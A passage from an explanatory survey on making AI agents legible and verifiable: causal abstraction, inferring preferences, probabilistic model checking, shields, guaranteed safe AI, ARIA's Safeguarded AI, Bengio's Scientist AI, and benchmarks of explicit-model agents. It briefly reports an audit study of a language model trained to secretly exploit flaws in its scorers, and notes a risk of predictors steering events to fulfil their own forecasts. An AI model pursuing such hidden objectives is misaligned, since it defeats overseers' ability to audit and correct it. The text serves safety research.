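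Geiger and colleagues say that part of a system represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in the task, and the part can misrepresent the property. If most faulty machines in summer are also hot, the agent's variable for faults can seem to meet all three criteria even if it tracks temperature. The inspector can separate the two by putting a sound machine in a hot room and a faulty one in a cold room. If the agent's belief follows the temperature, the variable is mislabeled.

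A label can also be too broad. In one psychology task, a child sees two pairs of pictures and says whether the pictures match in both pairs or differ in both. Suppose the child succeeds with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. A psychologist might propose that the child has an internal variable for "the second pair is the same". If the child then fails when arrows replace the faces, the variable represented at most "the two faces have the same expression". A label for a network's variable can likewise be too broad even if the network passes every test on the kinds of input its examiners tried.

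*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that a system and a simple model can agree under corresponding interventions without any indication of where the system represents each variable, so agreement alone does not determine the labels. The stricter version of causal abstraction, called constructive, assigns each variable in the simple model its own separate group of the system's parts, with a rule for reading the variable's value from that group.

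Preferences need the same scrutiny as beliefs. Wilson and colleagues argue that an active inference agent is transparent in meaning as well as in mechanism, because an observer can interpret its tables as beliefs and desires. This interpretation identifies an entry's role in the calculation, but not what the entry refers to. In their agents, preferences attach to observations, so an entry labelled "breakdown" in the factory agent's preference table refers to a reading on a breakdown sensor. An inspector could check the agent's preference by adding a plan that disconnects the sensor. If the agent prefers that plan to a repair, the description "wants to avoid breakdowns" is wrong.

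### No rival model fits as well

Choices alone cannot reveal what an agent believes and what it wants, because a stronger belief can make up for a weaker preference. Take a simpler factory agent that minimises its expected loss and places no value on information. Stopping a sound machine costs it 1.2, and running a faulty one costs it some larger amount. The agent should stop when

prior odds of a fault × likelihood ratio of the reading × loss from running a faulty machine > 1.2.

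The likelihood ratio is the probability of the reading if the machine is faulty divided by its probability if the machine is sound. It is 0.8/0.1 = 8 for the alarm and 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 for silence.

One agent starts with even odds of a fault and loses an extra 2.8 by running a faulty machine. Another starts with odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 0.2) and loses an extra 11.2. Multiplying the odds by the extra loss gives 2.8 for both agents (1 × 2.8 and ¼ × 11.2), so both stop the machine whenever a reading's likelihood ratio exceeds 0.43.

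| | Even odds, loss of 2.8 | Odds of 1 to 4, loss of 11.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a fault after an alarm | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Expected loss from running / stopping | 2.49 / 0.13 | 7.47 / 0.40 |
| Choice after an alarm | Stop | Stop |
| Belief in a fault after silence | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Expected loss from running / stopping | 0.51 / 0.98 | 0.59 / 1.14 |
| Choice after silence | Run | Run |

Replacing the alarm with a finer sensor would not help, because the two agents agree about every reading any sensor could give. An inspector whose only evidence is the agent's choices might pick the even-odds model and happen to be right. The model would then describe the agent correctly, with accurate labels and simple arithmetic, but the inspector would have no grounds for believing it.

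The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose both agents learn and accept that one machine in ten in a new batch is faulty. The agent with the smaller loss now stops only if the likelihood ratio exceeds 3.86, while the other stops above 0.96. A reading that is twice as probable from a faulty machine therefore makes the second agent stop but not the first. An inspector can test for this difference by giving the agent a known fault rate and seeing where its threshold falls. If the agent has a built-in model, reading the belief from its memory is easier, since 0.89 and 0.67 are plainly different.

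Random variation in an agent's choices can carry extra information. If the agents used the softmax function from the factory example, the second would choose more consistently after an alarm, because the gap between its options is larger. With three or more kinds of reading, an inspector who knew the likelihood ratios could in principle infer the prior odds. This works only if the agent's choices follow the softmax formula, which the inspector would have to establish separately.

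The two factory agents at least share a known decision rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, considered what happens when an observer doesn't know the rule either. They split an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The same behaviour fits an agent that perfectly pursues what it wants, an agent that wants the opposite and perfectly works against itself, and an agent whose planner ignores its wants. Choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward function doesn't help, because they proved that these absurd pairs are about as simple as any that fit. An observer therefore needs assumptions about the planner that can't be learned from behaviour, such as that people seldom act directly against their own interests.

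The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, shows that a model can fit an agent's decisions well without describing how the agent makes them. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. Under fairly mild conditions, every admissible rule is the best rule for some prior belief, or a limit of such rules. So any agent that follows an admissible rule behaves as if it had a prior and updated it by Bayes' rule, even if it actually uses a fixed lookup table.

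Da Costa and colleagues make a similar claim for active inference. They argue that any reinforcement learning agent, meaning one that learns from rewards, behaves like an active inference agent under some implicit model if it meets their descriptive assumptions. These require that the agent respond deterministically to its environment, that the agent and environment form a stochastic process, and that the possible histories be countable. They present this universality as an advantage, and it may well help researchers compare the assumptions behind different algorithms.

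A generative model that defines an agent's preferences by what is likely to happen is a poor basis for explaining the agent's decisions. In the derivation, the preference distribution is the probability of each future course of events given the agent's history so far, before anyone specifies what the agent will do next. An agent that often wrecks machines therefore counts as having some preference for wrecked machines, whatever its designers intended. If every agent that meets the assumptions has such a model, we learn nothing about how a particular agent reached its decisions by finding one for it.

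The same difficulty affects Wilson and colleagues' proposal to characterise AI systems, including those that do not use active inference, with a method from computational psychiatry. Psychiatrists build simulated agents that mimic the symptoms of a disorder and then look for the parameters that produce them. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that in psychiatry this method assumes the model is a biologically plausible map of what generates the symptoms. For an arbitrary AI system, somebody would have to show that the equivalent assumption holds, for example by fitting the parameters on one set of tasks and using them to predict behaviour on another.

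Looking inside the system rules out many rival explanations, but not always all of them. Geiger and colleagues describe two circuits for judging whether two pairs are alike. One compares the items in each pair and then compares the results. The other computes the whole answer in a single step. It also compares the items in the first pair but never uses the result. The circuits behave identically, and if the experimenter allows complicated enough interventions, the second implements the first one's algorithm. Geiger and colleagues share the intuition that this algorithm would be a bad explanation of the second circuit, but they attribute that intuition to what people expect of an explanation, not to the definition of implementation.

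### A person can follow the model

Even if every table in the factory with a million possible states had accurate labels and every decision followed from the tables, no one could keep enough of the model in mind to see why the agent stopped a particular machine. An experimenter can test whether people can follow a model by asking those who did not build it to predict the agent's choices in new cases, then planting a mistake and seeing whether they notice.

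*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports several pre-registered experiments of this sort, in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used two features of an apartment for some participants and eight for others. Within each group, some could see the weight the model gave each feature, while others saw only its prediction.

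Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting the price it would give a new apartment, but they were no more inclined to follow its advice. People who could see inside a model were also worse at spotting and correcting its large mistakes, such as the price it gave a small apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suggest that information overload was the cause. An auditor needs to be able to reproduce a model's output and also to tell when it is wrong, and the first ability does not guarantee the second. For example, someone who can recalculate the factory agent's 0.60 may still fail to ask whether 0.01 was a sensible preference for a breakdown.

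People's opinions of an explanation are not a reliable substitute for such tests. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal asked participants to predict the outputs of classifiers with and without explanations produced by five methods, and found clear benefits in only a few cases. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. This weakens the evidence from the 12 people who judged Merhout and Inclezan's nurse-scheduling program, because they reported whether its explanation made sense without having to predict anything.

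The evidence for access to a model's internals is more encouraging when specialists are looking for something specific. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to exploit flaws in the systems that score such models, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed. But four teams is a small sample, and the successful teams had both weights and data, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

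None of these experiments used an agent that acts on explicit beliefs and preferences. Still, the results give designers of such agents good reason to test whether inspectors can find planted errors, since a clear display may help inspectors predict an agent's decisions while making it harder for them to correct its mistakes.

### The model is accurate where the agent made the decision

An agent's false belief can still help to explain its decision. If the factory agent ran a broken machine because it put the probability of a fault at 0.47, that number helps to explain the breakdown whether or not it was well founded. Wilson and colleagues similarly write that an agent needs some belief about the world, and that having a model matters more than whether the model is correct. But to explain a decision, the inspector's model of the agent has to be accurate for that decision.

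A model can have a high average score and still fail on the decisions people most want explained. Suppose an engineer recovers a simple model that reproduces 9,900 of an agent's 10,000 decisions. Its parts correspond to real parts of the agent, and its labels are accurate. But the agent has had 20 accidents, and 10 of them resulted from the 100 decisions that the model gets wrong. The model is 99% accurate overall but right about only half of the decisions that led to accidents. Its errors are likely to cluster this way because accidents tend to happen in unusual situations, where a simplified model has had the fewest examples to fit.

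Causal abstraction has the same weakness. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) treats how well an abstraction holds elsewhere as depending partly on the conditions under which researchers learn it. Sutter's flexible maps are an extreme case, since they worked for one set of names and failed for another. To check a particular decision, an inspector can run both the agent and the model on the recorded inputs, compare their outputs, and then repeat the swaps with small variations on those inputs. This gives much stronger evidence about the decision than a swap test on ordinary cases from the previous month.

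If an agent with a built-in model computes its beliefs approximately, the inspector has to run the same approximation with the same settings. Exact Bayesian updating would only explain what an ideal agent with the same tables would have done.

However, a model that fits an agent perfectly can fail to explain its mistakes. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that judges nearly all pairs correctly but treats one mismatched pair as a match. A model with an exception for that pair would fit the network exactly, but under that model the network makes no mistake, because the exception is part of the rule. A simpler model without the exception gets the case wrong, but it lets an investigator say that the network mistakenly treated two different things as the same, which is probably what the owner wants to know. The investigator can keep the simpler model as long as the report also lists the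 known cases where the agent departs from it.

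## What can be proved about an agent from its model?

The factory's owner may care more about how many machines the agent will break next year than about why it ran one of them. An explicit model can help with both. If the owner sets a limit of one breakdown per hundred working cycles, an engineer can use the model to calculate, before the agent runs any machines, whether it will stay within that limit.

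That calculation settles only part of the matter, because there are three separate questions. The first is whether the agent follows its model, which an engineer can answer by proving the code correct or recomputing past decisions. A sign error like the one in Basaran and colleagues' pseudocode would mean that it does not. The second is whether the behaviour that the model implies stays within the limit, which is a mathematical question. The third is whether the model fits the factory, which only measurements of real machines and alarms can answer. People use the word "verified" for all three, but proving one does not prove the others.

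### Computing the chance of a breakdown

Probabilistic model checking is the usual method for answering the mathematical question. An engineer lists the possible states of the agent and its surroundings and gives the probability of each transition between them. The engineer then writes the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, and a program checks whether the requirement holds. The factory agent's tables supply the probabilities of faults, alarms and breakdowns, and its decision rule supplies the probability that it runs the machine.

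In a logic called PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), the owner's limit is

P≤0.01 [ F≤1 *breakdown* ],

which means that the probability of a breakdown at some point within one cycle is at most 0.01. To keep the sums short, assume that each cycle brings a new machine and that the agent always runs a machine whose alarm stays silent.

| Machine | Alarm | Probability | Chance that the agent runs it | Contribution to breakdowns |
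|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Sounds | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.048 |
| Faulty | Silent | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Sound | Sounds | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Sound | Silent | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |

The agent breaks a machine in 0.068 of cycles, nearly seven times the limit.

Over several cycles, the chance of a breakdown depends on the model's transitions. If the agent gets a new machine every cycle, the chance of at least one breakdown in ten cycles is 1 − 0.932¹⁰, or 0.51. If the agent keeps the same machine, any fault persists, and the agent ignores earlier alarms, the chance is only 0.10, because nine machines in ten are sound and never break. The chance of a breakdown in the first cycle is 0.068 in both cases.

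When a requirement has no time limit, the program solves a set of equations, one for each state. If *x*(*s*) is the probability of ever reaching a breakdown from state *s*, then

*x*(*s*) = Σ P(*s* → *s*′) *x*(*s*′),

with *x* = 1 for a breakdown and *x* = 0 for states that can never lead to one. This is easy for a handful of states, but the factory with twenty yes-or-no facts needs about a million equations. Each further fact doubles that number, and the agent's memory multiplies it again. If the agent learns from breakdowns, the program needs separate states for everything the agent might have learned. A proof about the agent as delivered does not cover the agent it becomes.

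In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme, Ammann proposes using certificates for systems that are too large for older techniques. A certificate is a compact mathematical object that proves a property and is much easier to check than to find. Ammann proposes that AI systems search for certificates while a small, trusted program checks them. To limit the chance of ever reaching a bad state, a certificate can give each state a score that is never negative, is at least 1 in every bad state, and never rises on average from one step to the next. The starting score is then an upper limit on that chance. For example, a factory machine could score 1 if it is broken or faulty, 0 if it is sound and 0.1 if it is unexamined. These scores meet the conditions whatever the agent does, so no agent has more than a one in ten chance of breaking an unexamined machine. This proof needs no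 information about how the agent decides, but its limit is ten times the one the owner wants.

### Blocking the dangerous action

An engineer can also use the model to restrict the agent with a shield, which is a filter between the agent and its controls. Before the agent starts work, a program calculates how low the probability of breaking the requirement can be kept after each possible action in each state. The shield then removes any action for which this probability is too high, and the agent chooses from the rest.

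In the factory, a shield could forbid running a machine after an alarm. This would remove 0.048 of the breakdown probability and leave 0.02. In every hundred cycles, it would prevent about five breakdowns but keep idle about five sound machines that the agent would have run.

The result is still twice the limit, because the alarm misses a fifth of faults and a silent faulty machine looks like a silent sound one. The shield could reach 0.01 by stopping half of the silent machines at random, but this would idle about 40 sound machines for every breakdown it prevented. An alarm that missed only one fault in ten would be a better way to reach 0.01. A shield that blocked every action with a risk above 0.01 would shut down the factory, because running even a silent machine carries a 0.024 chance of a breakdown, according to the model.

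Now suppose that the alarm really misses two fifths of faults. The shielded agent then breaks machines in 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 of cycles, double the calculated figure, even though the arithmetic was correct and the shield blocked every action it should have. Such an error can easily enter a model. If an engineer tested the alarm on ten faulty machines and it missed two, the natural estimate would be one fifth, but an alarm that really misses two fifths of faults misses two or fewer in a test of ten about one time in six.

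A more cautious engineer would give the model checker a range for the alarm's miss rate. If the alarm missed 20 faults in 100 trials, its true miss rate plausibly lies between 0.13 and 0.29, which puts the shielded breakdown rate between 0.013 and 0.029. The engineer can then claim a breakdown rate of at most 0.029, if the true miss rate is in the range and the alarm works in the factory as it did in the trials.

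### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building powerful AI systems around conditional guarantees of this kind. Each system needs a world model that predicts the effects of its outputs, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a proof or a numerical bound, which holds relative to the world model. In the factory, the world model consists of the tables for faults, alarms and breakdowns, the specification is the limit of 0.01, and the verifier is the model checker. The paper also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution.

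The AI system can remain a black box because the verifier checks its behaviour or outputs against a world model that may have played no part in producing them. This kind of guarantee can therefore show that an agent's action was acceptable without explaining why the agent chose it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable agent, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. They accept that the reverse may be true in some domains.

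"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10, according to how much safety each would provide. A verifier that does an exact calculation like the factory's would get a 9, the grade for a sound bound on the probability of failure. But a high verifier grade doesn't make an alarm figure based on ten trials any more reliable.

A formula in the paper shows how uncertainty about the model weakens a proof. If the model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. For *ε* = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 0.37. Using the formula also requires knowing *ε*, which can't be calculated from the model itself.

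### Safeguarded AI by late 2026

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has backed this approach with £59 million through the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed until Ammann took over. The programme's original aim was to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams that were to develop quantitative guarantees for AI systems.

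The programme then dropped a strand of machine-learning research because its leadership expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop, as they explained in an interview that ARIA (2025) published that November. Ammann reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to mathematical tools, and that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where it is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure.

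One of the earlier teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and picked out promising uses. It is still working with companies to build and test systems. Neither Ammann's plan nor ARIA's account reports a quantitative safety guarantee that anyone has compared with a system's operating record. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so these are interim results.

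Ammann's main evidence that proofs can hold up in practice comes from HACMS, an older American military research programme. Its formally verified components, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. Software is a favourable case, since programmers can state exactly what each instruction should do. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

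Ammann also asks whether the agent follows its model, in a form that matters to buyers and regulators. Someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system they are about to use. She treats this as an open problem in her plan.

### Scientist AI by late 2026

Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, is pursuing a design called Scientist AI, which replaces the handwritten tables with a large learned model. Its core is the Predictor, a neural network that learns to estimate the probability that statements in ordinary language are true. A guardrail uses those estimates to block risky outputs. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the system compares the predicted consequences with preset safety thresholds before allowing it. The guardrail is thus a shield with a learned world model. The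 model's variables have readable names, such as "the patch will crash the server", but the computation that links them happens inside an unlabelled network.

Two features are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. Its training data record most text as something a particular source said, so that the Predictor learns to explain people's claims and aims without adopting them. Its training also never rewards a prediction for the effects of releasing it.

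Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a theorem about the chance that training nevertheless yields a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, releasing its answers would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. They group possible Predictors into bands by their score on the training objective. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. At every stage of training,

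P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous at first, and training made dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common within each band, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines of algebra. Showing that *C* and *R* are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect *C* to be small because training contains no signal that favours harmful effects, and *R* to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. As an example, they imagine a mental-health chatbot that has 100 critical exchanges with each of 100 users, and suppose that one Predictor in a hundred would make any given error in the dangerous direction. If the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 would be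 10^(−20,000).

The paper presents that figure as an illustration and says that the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so tiny because it assumes independence, and errors in learned models can share a cause. A network that wrongly learned to treat one kind of reply as harmless could make thousands of the errors at once, just as one wrong entry for the alarm leads to misjudging every silent machine in the factory. The paper suggests testing the claim by searching narrow bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute a small *R*, though finding none would not establish that *R* is small.

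The theorem also measures danger by what ideal reasoning would conclude from the training data, which may differ from the truth. If the data made a poor alarm look reliable, a perfectly honest Predictor would underestimate the risk, and this would not count as a failure under the theorem. Even if each output passes the guardrail, the total risk may still be unacceptable. Bengio and colleagues treat acceptable total risk as a further condition that would have to be established for a real deployment.

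The paper specifies what the conversion of training text must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for it, and leaves empirical tests to future work. None of the papers listed by LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop the design, reports a trained Predictor. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing power to train and evaluate core components at scale. In September, LawZero (2026) announced funding of up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. By late 2026, Scientist AI therefore had a detailed theory and funding to test it, but no published evidence that a Predictor behaves as the theory requires.

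### People, the open world and the meaning of harm

Many safety requirements depend on what people will do, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. They therefore propose a world model that lists everything a person might do, rather than predicting what the person will do. The verifier then has to show that the requirement holds in every case.

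This keeps the proof valid but can make it useless. If the factory's operator is free to switch off the alarm, the shielded agent may end up running every machine, and the best limit anyone can prove is 0.1, the rate of faults. Assuming that the operator switches it off in at most one cycle in twenty lowers the limit to 0.024, but somebody then has to justify that figure. People also adapt to machines. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that road tests of self-driving cars may mislead if other drivers become more aggressive around the cars over time. A world model fitted to the same drivers would have the same problem.

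A broader objection is that the world is too complex for any model to support such guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This works only for uncertainties somebody thought to include. A range for the alarm's miss rate does not help if the danger is a gas leak that the model has no variable for.

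They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But a model accurate enough for the AI to act on may be unreadable to auditors and too large for a verifier. An agent can also cause harm without an accurate model, as the factory agent does when it breaks machines because it is wrong about them. Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model exposes those assumptions to criticism. For example, an owner who sees "misses one fault in five" in a table can ask how that rate was estimated.

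Writing the specification is just as hard. An agent can satisfy a limit on breakdowns by never running a machine. If the owner also requires the agent to run at least 80% of sound machines, the model shows that no agent relying on this alarm can meet both requirements, because at a breakdown rate of 0.01 it can run at most 45% of them. An explicit model is useful here even without a proof of safety, because it reveals the conflict before anyone builds the agent.

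No such calculation is available for a requirement like "never give harmful advice". Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute may match people's judgement in ordinary use but stop matching it once a capable system optimises for the substitute, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, that AI can help by finding cases where two candidate specifications differ, and that narrow specifications are already valuable. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The case for narrow specifications is strong, and ARIA's move towards software security fits it, but this case offers much less support for guarantees about general-purpose assistants.

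Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve alignment by itself. They say theirs can be imperfect because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it, and the Predictor never pursues it as a goal. An agent whose plans must pass the guardrail might still search for harmful plans that the definition does not cover. The theorem does not extend to agents built around the Predictor or to people who deliberately try to fool it.

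### Comparing predictions with what happens

Once a system is running, its operators can check whether the world behaves as the model predicts. Ammann's plan includes monitors that do this, along with systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The backup matters because shutting down isn't always safe. The factory can halt its machines, but a self-driving car needs something to bring it to a stop, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues, so each proof has to cover fewer steps.

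In the shielded factory, the model predicts two breakdowns in every hundred cycles, and the poorer alarm produces four. If the model were correct, a monitor that halts production after five or more breakdowns in a hundred cycles would halt it wrongly about 5% of the time. It would catch the poorer alarm only 37% of the time. Over 500 cycles, a threshold of 16 breakdowns wrongly halts production about as often and catches the poorer alarm about 85% of the time, but by then about 20 machines have broken. Testing the alarm on a hundred machines with known faults would reveal the difference without breaking any.

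Some errors in the model cannot be detected from the observations. Suppose 15% of machines are faulty, instead of the 10% the model assumes, but the alarm catches 87% of faults and goes off for only 4.7% of healthy machines. Alarms still occur in 17% of cycles and breakdowns in 2%, as the model predicts. The shield stops every machine that sets off the alarm, so nobody learns that most of them are faulty. If the owner later removed the shield, the breakdown rate would rise to 9.8%, not the 6.8% the model predicts.

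How operators may use such findings depends on the design. In Scientist AI, they may add new observations to the data for a later Predictor. But they may not choose between versions of the current Predictor by comparing the accuracy of their predictions after release, because that could favour versions that influence events to make their own predictions come true.

Monitoring is least useful when a single failure is intolerable, because the first observation that contradicts the model may be the accident. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with that failure rate would have a 37% chance of passing the test. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, the car would have to drive about three million miles without a failure, on roads and among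 drivers like those it will meet later.

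## How capable are agents built on explicit models?

The factory agent receives one alarm signal and chooses between two actions. Researchers have built explicit-model agents that play video games, run part of a mobile network and predict what basketball players will do next. Nearly all the published scores come from the agents' developers, and most of the tasks are games or small testbeds.

### Learning the objects in a video game

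*AXIOM* (Heins et al., 2025) describes an active inference agent from VERSES that learns simple games from screen pixels without neural networks. It groups the pixels into objects, each with a position, a colour and a shape, and sorts the objects into types. It also learns a set of simple motions, such as a ball in free flight or a paddle moving left. It predicts what an object will do next from the object's type, the player's action and the distance to the nearest other object. When nothing in the model explains a new frame, the agent adds a component, and every 500 frames it tries to merge components that do the same job. It plays by simulating plans in this model and choosing the one with the lowest expected free energy.

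The developers tested AXIOM on ten games they designed, which used single-coloured shapes, and allowed only 10,000 steps of play. They compared it with two agents that use neural networks. BBF learns which actions lead to reward without modelling the game, while DreamerV3 learns a world model. AXIOM had between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. The scores are total rewards, averaged over ten runs.

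| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM with one number set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −76 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 34 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −18 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −22 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 234 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 209 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 189 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 231 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 192 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −38 |

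The standard AXIOM beats both rivals in six games, ties with one of them in two, and comes last in Cross and Drive. The paper claims that AXIOM does at least as well as both rivals in every game, but its table contradicts this. Where the rivals seemed no better than random after 10,000 steps, the developers found that the rivals improved with more play. The comparison therefore measures how fast the agents learn, and AXIOM has a very large lead in games such as Gold and Hunt.

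When the developers removed expected free energy's information term, which makes the agent curious, the average score rose in eight of the ten games, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In Cross it rose from −68 to −7. Heins and colleagues explain that the term can lead the agent into states that are informative but bad for its performance, as it does with the factory agent.

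The labels proved useful when the developers changed the objects' colours halfway through a game. AXIOM treated the recoloured objects as new types, and its score dipped while it relearned how they behaved. Because the model has a variable for colour, the developers could specify in advance that colours might change and have the agent recognise objects by shape alone. This restored its performance without any retraining.

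No independent group appears to have published a rerun of these tests. AXIOM also benefits from assumptions that closely match its tasks. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) points out that AXIOM assumes separate objects that seldom interact and whose motion is piecewise linear, as in arcade games. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions by hand. Active inference as a whole is still at about this scale. *JAXbounce* (October 2026) offered a Pong-like game as a benchmark for going "beyond low dimensional environments".

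### Dividing a mobile cell's capacity

BRAIN, the network agent of Basaran and colleagues, runs on real radio equipment, although the testbed has only one cell and two devices. Every few tens of milliseconds, it reads the data rate, queue length and number of delivered blocks for each of three kinds of traffic. It uses these to estimate the probabilities that demand for each kind is low, medium or high, and an operator can watch the estimates change. In one plot, the agent initially assigns a high probability to high demand for high-speed traffic. When demand drops, the probability spreads across all three levels, then concentrates again after the agent gathers information. The paper doesn't report how often the most probable level was correct.

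Basaran and colleagues compared BRAIN with a fixed rule for sharing capacity and with five reinforcement learning agents that use neural networks. BRAIN earned the most reward and most often met the targets for all three kinds of traffic. When traffic suddenly surged, its performance fell least and recovered fastest. In the abstract, they report an advantage in robustness of "up to 28.3%", but they don't specify the rival or measure behind that figure elsewhere in the paper. For traffic that needs short delays, they report how much capacity each agent reserved rather than the delays themselves. The amount of training is also unclear, because they describe 100,000 steps of 20 milliseconds each as several hours, but that many steps would take about 33 minutes.

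The paper also leaves unclear how much of BRAIN is legible. People chose the three demand levels, the service targets and the available actions. But the paper calls the generative model "deep" and describes its architecture as comparable to that of the rivals' networks, which have five layers of about 30 neurons. It doesn't specify which of BRAIN's probabilities come from a network. An operator can read the agent's belief that demand is high but may not be able to trace how the agent reached it.

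### Rules for habits, and the network underneath

*Learning Human Habits with Rule-Guided Active Inference* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses active inference to predict what people do in basketball, car-following, medical diagnosis and a video game. In familiar situations, the model applies a rule, such as braking when the car ahead is very close and the driver is cautious. In unfamiliar ones, it plans using expected free energy.

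It learns the rules in two alternating phases. In the "wake" phase, it collects combinations of situation, intention and action that reliably reduce free energy from real sequences of behaviour. In the "sleep" phase, it generates sequences from its world model and uses them to strengthen some rules and discard others. Gong and colleagues report more accurate predictions than they got from deep learning, logic-based methods, language models and earlier active inference models.

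A rule about braking looks as easy to read as anything in the factory agent's tables. But each decision takes three steps, and only the last two are legible:

1. A neural network converts the history of observations and actions into a list of numbers, *S*, which describes the outside world, and an intention, *m*, such as "cautious".
2. The model compares these with the rule's stored situation, *S*\*, and stored intention, *m*\*. The rule applies if *m* = *m*\* and κ(*S*, *S*\*) ≥ τ, where κ measures how similar the two lists are and τ is a threshold.
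3. The model predicts the rule's action, which is to brake.

"The car ahead is very close" is a description of *S*\*, which Gong and colleagues concede people cannot directly interpret. To interpret it, an inspector has to use the learned world model to reconstruct the kind of scene it represents. If the network gave a shadow on the road nearly the same numbers as a close car, the model would predict braking, and the rule would look just as sensible. The opaque part comes first in this system, so everything legible depends on it, whereas in the layered architecture of 2023 it comes last.

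The intentions also need checking, because a language model suggests how many there should be and what each one means. The preferences explain even less because, as in Da Costa and colleagues' derivation, a preferred outcome is simply one to which the model assigns a high probability.

### World models written as programs

A language model can also write the whole world model as a program. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with the more common approach, in which the language model itself simulates the world by predicting what an action would do. In WorldCoder, an early example of the programming approach, the language model writes the simulator in Python. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that people can then inspect, replay and verify the code separately from the model that wrote it.

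Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such an agent in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). They gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and five recorded games. Gemini wrote a program with functions for the legal moves, the effect of each move, what each player can see and who wins. The researchers turned every recorded move into a test of the program, and Gemini revised the code until it passed every test or the attempts ran out. A conventional search algorithm then chose each move by running 1,000 simulations in the program, without using Gemini or any other neural network.

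The tests covered ten games, four of them invented so that Gemini could not have seen them before. In nine of the ten, the search algorithm matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly. In the five games without hidden information, the algorithm played about as well as it did with the game's real code.

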